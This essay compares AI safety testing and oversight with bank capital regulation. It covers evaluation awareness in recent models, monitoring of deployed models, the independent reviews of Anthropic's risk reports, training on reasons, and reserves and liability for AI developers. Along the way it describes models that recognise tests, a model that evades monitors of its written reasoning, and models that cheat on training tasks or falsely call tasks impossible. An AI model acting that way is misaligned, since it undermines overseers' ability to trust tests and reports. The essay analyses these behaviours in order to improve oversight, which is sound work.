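A held-out test becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between models. If each unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries up to 20 of them and releases the first that passes has about a 64 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model. This can happen even if no model was trained on the test and nobody cheated. Keeping a final test for a single use helps, as does having an outside body hold it and count the attempts.

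A bank learns of an inspection from a letter, but a model may recognize a test from its content, such as an oddly convenient temptation or a company that does not exist. Evidence of this evaluation awareness is growing. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The finding comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its new models on November 17. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had already listed evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests could show.

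Both models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but a model's awareness of being tested does not by itself show that it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Awareness does make a good score weaker evidence, much as a German bank's safe securities portfolio on the date of a review was weak evidence of what it held six months later.

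Awareness can also do harm in the opposite direction. A model that has learned to treat strange situations as tests may take risks in a real one, such as Anthropic's security exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet.

Monitoring a model in actual use has much the same effect as averaging a bank's leverage ratio over a whole quarter. OpenAI said in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use of the model that involved tools, and that this took significant computing power. Such monitoring removes the difference between test conditions and actual use, provided that the monitor can interpret the model's behavior. OpenAI also reported in the card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra's successor was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

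Developers must also act on what they find, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did so too late. A developer with a model ready for release has a stronger reason to put off acting on a bad result than a bank examiner has, so it makes sense to decide before the test what the response will be.

### Developers' reports on their own risks

An AI company that assesses the danger of its own models is in much the same position as a bank with an internal model, because a low risk estimate saves it money and time. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful example because outsiders have checked them in some detail.

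One threshold in the company's safety policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with automated research accounting for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company's August 2026 report said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The company expressed less certainty in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

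METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed this early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

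On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' findings as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

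One estimate just below a threshold cannot show that the company repeated the pattern of the German banks, whose estimates were too low exactly where they mattered. The company gave a reason for thinking its estimate was too high, and it later declared the threshold met without waiting for proof from finished models, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to avoid the threshold. It is more troubling that the public report gave a firmer impression than the private one.

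In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. A bank would make the same error if it recorded a loan with a missing file as in good standing. METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence from outside the report supported it.

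The August report also rested on less solid measurements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary with a cybersecurity focus, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. It also mentions that the company had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests. When tests saturate, judgment has to replace them, and the German evidence suggests that an interested party's estimates drift when they depend on judgment.

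Outside review helps, but the company under review sets some of the terms. METR spent eleven weeks studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company also had the right to veto publication of a separate review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions. A bank cannot veto its supervisor's findings, but supervisors keep most of their findings secret too.

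Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and argued that the information was commercially sensitive. If faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, secrecy benefits the public as well as Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell how much it benefits each. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it.

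There is also a case for tempering criticism of such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. If candor brings only criticism, voluntary reports will become blander. Banks, by contrast, were required by law to report.

Some lessons about internal models carry over almost unchanged. A single threshold at a factor of 2 makes small differences matter too much, since estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same but have different consequences. Safeguards that tighten in steps from 1.3 or 1.5 would give developers less to gain from understating the estimate. Estrella's idea of keeping a bank's own estimate separate from its minimum requirement also applies. A rule based on something easier to check, such as computing power, could set the minimum, and the developer's report could inform a discussion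 about extra safeguards.

Colliard's remedy of penalizing estimates that prove too low is harder to apply to AI companies than to banks. METR's best guess was that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. A company could therefore be wrong by a third in good faith, and outsiders would need many forecasts to tell bias from bad luck. Banks' trading models produce a result every day, while a company that publishes a risk report every six months gives outsiders only two results a year.

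Competition also discourages companies from adopting stricter rules alone. Anthropic's policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes the company as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Banks make the same complaint about rules stricter than those their foreign rivals face.

### Training on reasons

AI developers, unlike bank regulators, can also change what the agent is trying to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compares several ways of doing so in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of its behavior improved its score on that test, but it did no better in separate audits.

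Other training worked more broadly. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. It also helped to train on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems that behave well.

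Training on test-like cases failed much as stress tests do when banks know what the test is. The banks improve the measured result and leave the rest alone. Training on reasons succeeded, which has no equivalent in banking and is the best evidence so far that a developer can close gaps in a specification without first finding each one.

The evidence for this is limited, because the models were older ones from a single developer and the audits were themselves tests, which a more capable model might recognize. Even a model that has learned good reasons can misjudge a case, or lose what it learned during later training that rewards it for finishing tasks. Caps and outcome checks are useful in all these cases, and they have few drawbacks if the model is as well-meaning as it seems.

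### Incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply economic and legal research on contracts that cannot cover every case to AI. Such contracts leave gaps because the parties cannot foresee every event, describe it precisely or prove later that it happened. A developer who writes a reward for an AI system has the same difficulties, so the paper treats a flawed reward as an incomplete contract.

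Strong incentives can be a mistake when an employer can measure only part of a job. High pay for the measured part draws effort away from the rest, so a flat wage may work better. A developer could similarly weaken a model's incentive to cheat in training by rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible. Suppose the model earns 1 for a task that appears complete, 0 if the developer catches it cheating, and r for an honest report. On an impossible task, cheating earns more on average than reporting honestly only if the chance of escaping detection is greater than r. If honest reports earn nothing, any chance of escaping detection makes cheating the better choice. If they earn 0.6, the developer needs to catch only 40 percent of cheats to remove that advantage. But the model may then start calling difficult tasks impossible, so the developer has to check those reports as well.

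More broadly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that shared norms and institutions fill the gaps in contracts between people. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows what others expect and what a court or a boss would say. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes knocks the vase over. The paper therefore proposes building AI systems that can work out what a community's norms would imply in cases their instructions don't cover.

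Modern language models already contain a lot of information about such norms, so the harder part is getting them to act on it when a reward favors something else. Banks' lawyers knew what regulators would have thought of conduits, but an unwritten standard restrained the banks only where somebody was prepared to enforce it, as supervisors eventually did with macro hedges. For an AI system, the enforcement would have to come from training or from a monitor that can stop an action for violating a rule's purpose even when it complies with the wording.

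### What could serve as capital

Every response discussed so far tries to reduce errors in measuring risk. Capital instead absorbs losses after the measure has failed, and nobody needs to know in advance where the error will be. In the illustration, the agent stays under the cap while its true risk is 30, three times what the developer intended. A developer who thinks the people and systems around the agent can absorb 30 might therefore set the budget at 10 and keep the remaining 20 as a margin for such errors.

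For most AI systems, this buffer will consist of ways to limit or undo damage rather than money. Backups let a company restore files that an agent deletes, a waiting period before large payments leaves time to cancel them, isolated networks keep a failure from spreading, and spare staff can take over by hand. Like bank capital, these safeguards look wasteful in good years. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to cut back on them as its agents prove reliable, just when it is giving those agents more to do.

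Buffers of this kind work only for harm that someone can repair or outlast. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment would only limit the damage from a released pathogen. When an action risks harm that no one could repair or outlast, a flat ban backed by several different kinds of checks fits better than a budget, because a budget lets an agent offset a small chance of disaster with good behavior elsewhere.

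Some people have proposed that AI companies hold financial reserves, much as banks hold capital, with larger reserves for riskier models. The argument rests on limited liability. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1 percent chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the owners can lose only their 100, so their expected loss is 1. If they had to put up another 200 of their own money, their expected loss would rise to 3, and victims would have 300 to claim instead of 100. The owners would then have more reason to be careful, though still far less than the harm warrants.

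A reserve that depended on a model's risk grade would bring back the problem of the 1988 Accord, because companies would design models and tests to earn a better grade. Nobody can yet measure the risk of misaligned behavior as well as banks measure defaults. Basing the reserve on revenue would miss models that a company uses only internally. As Brinsa points out, a model can be in use inside a company while the public record still ends with the previous generation. A flat reserve per unit of computing power would cover internal use and leave less to manipulate. Any extra reserve for risky models would be added to that flat amount.

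The reserve would also have to hold its value when the company needed it. A bank's capital can finance loans because a loss on some of them usually leaves the others worth something. An AI company's data centers and shares might lose most of their value on the day one of its models caused a catastrophe, so the reserve would need to be in safe assets unrelated to AI.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes instead that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and that companies be required to carry liability insurance. This would make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never afford. The insurer, with its own money at stake, would also have a reason to check the company's estimates. But an insurer that relies on the company's tests inherits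 their errors. Like AIG in 2008, it could also face all its claims at once, because many copies of a model could share a single failure.
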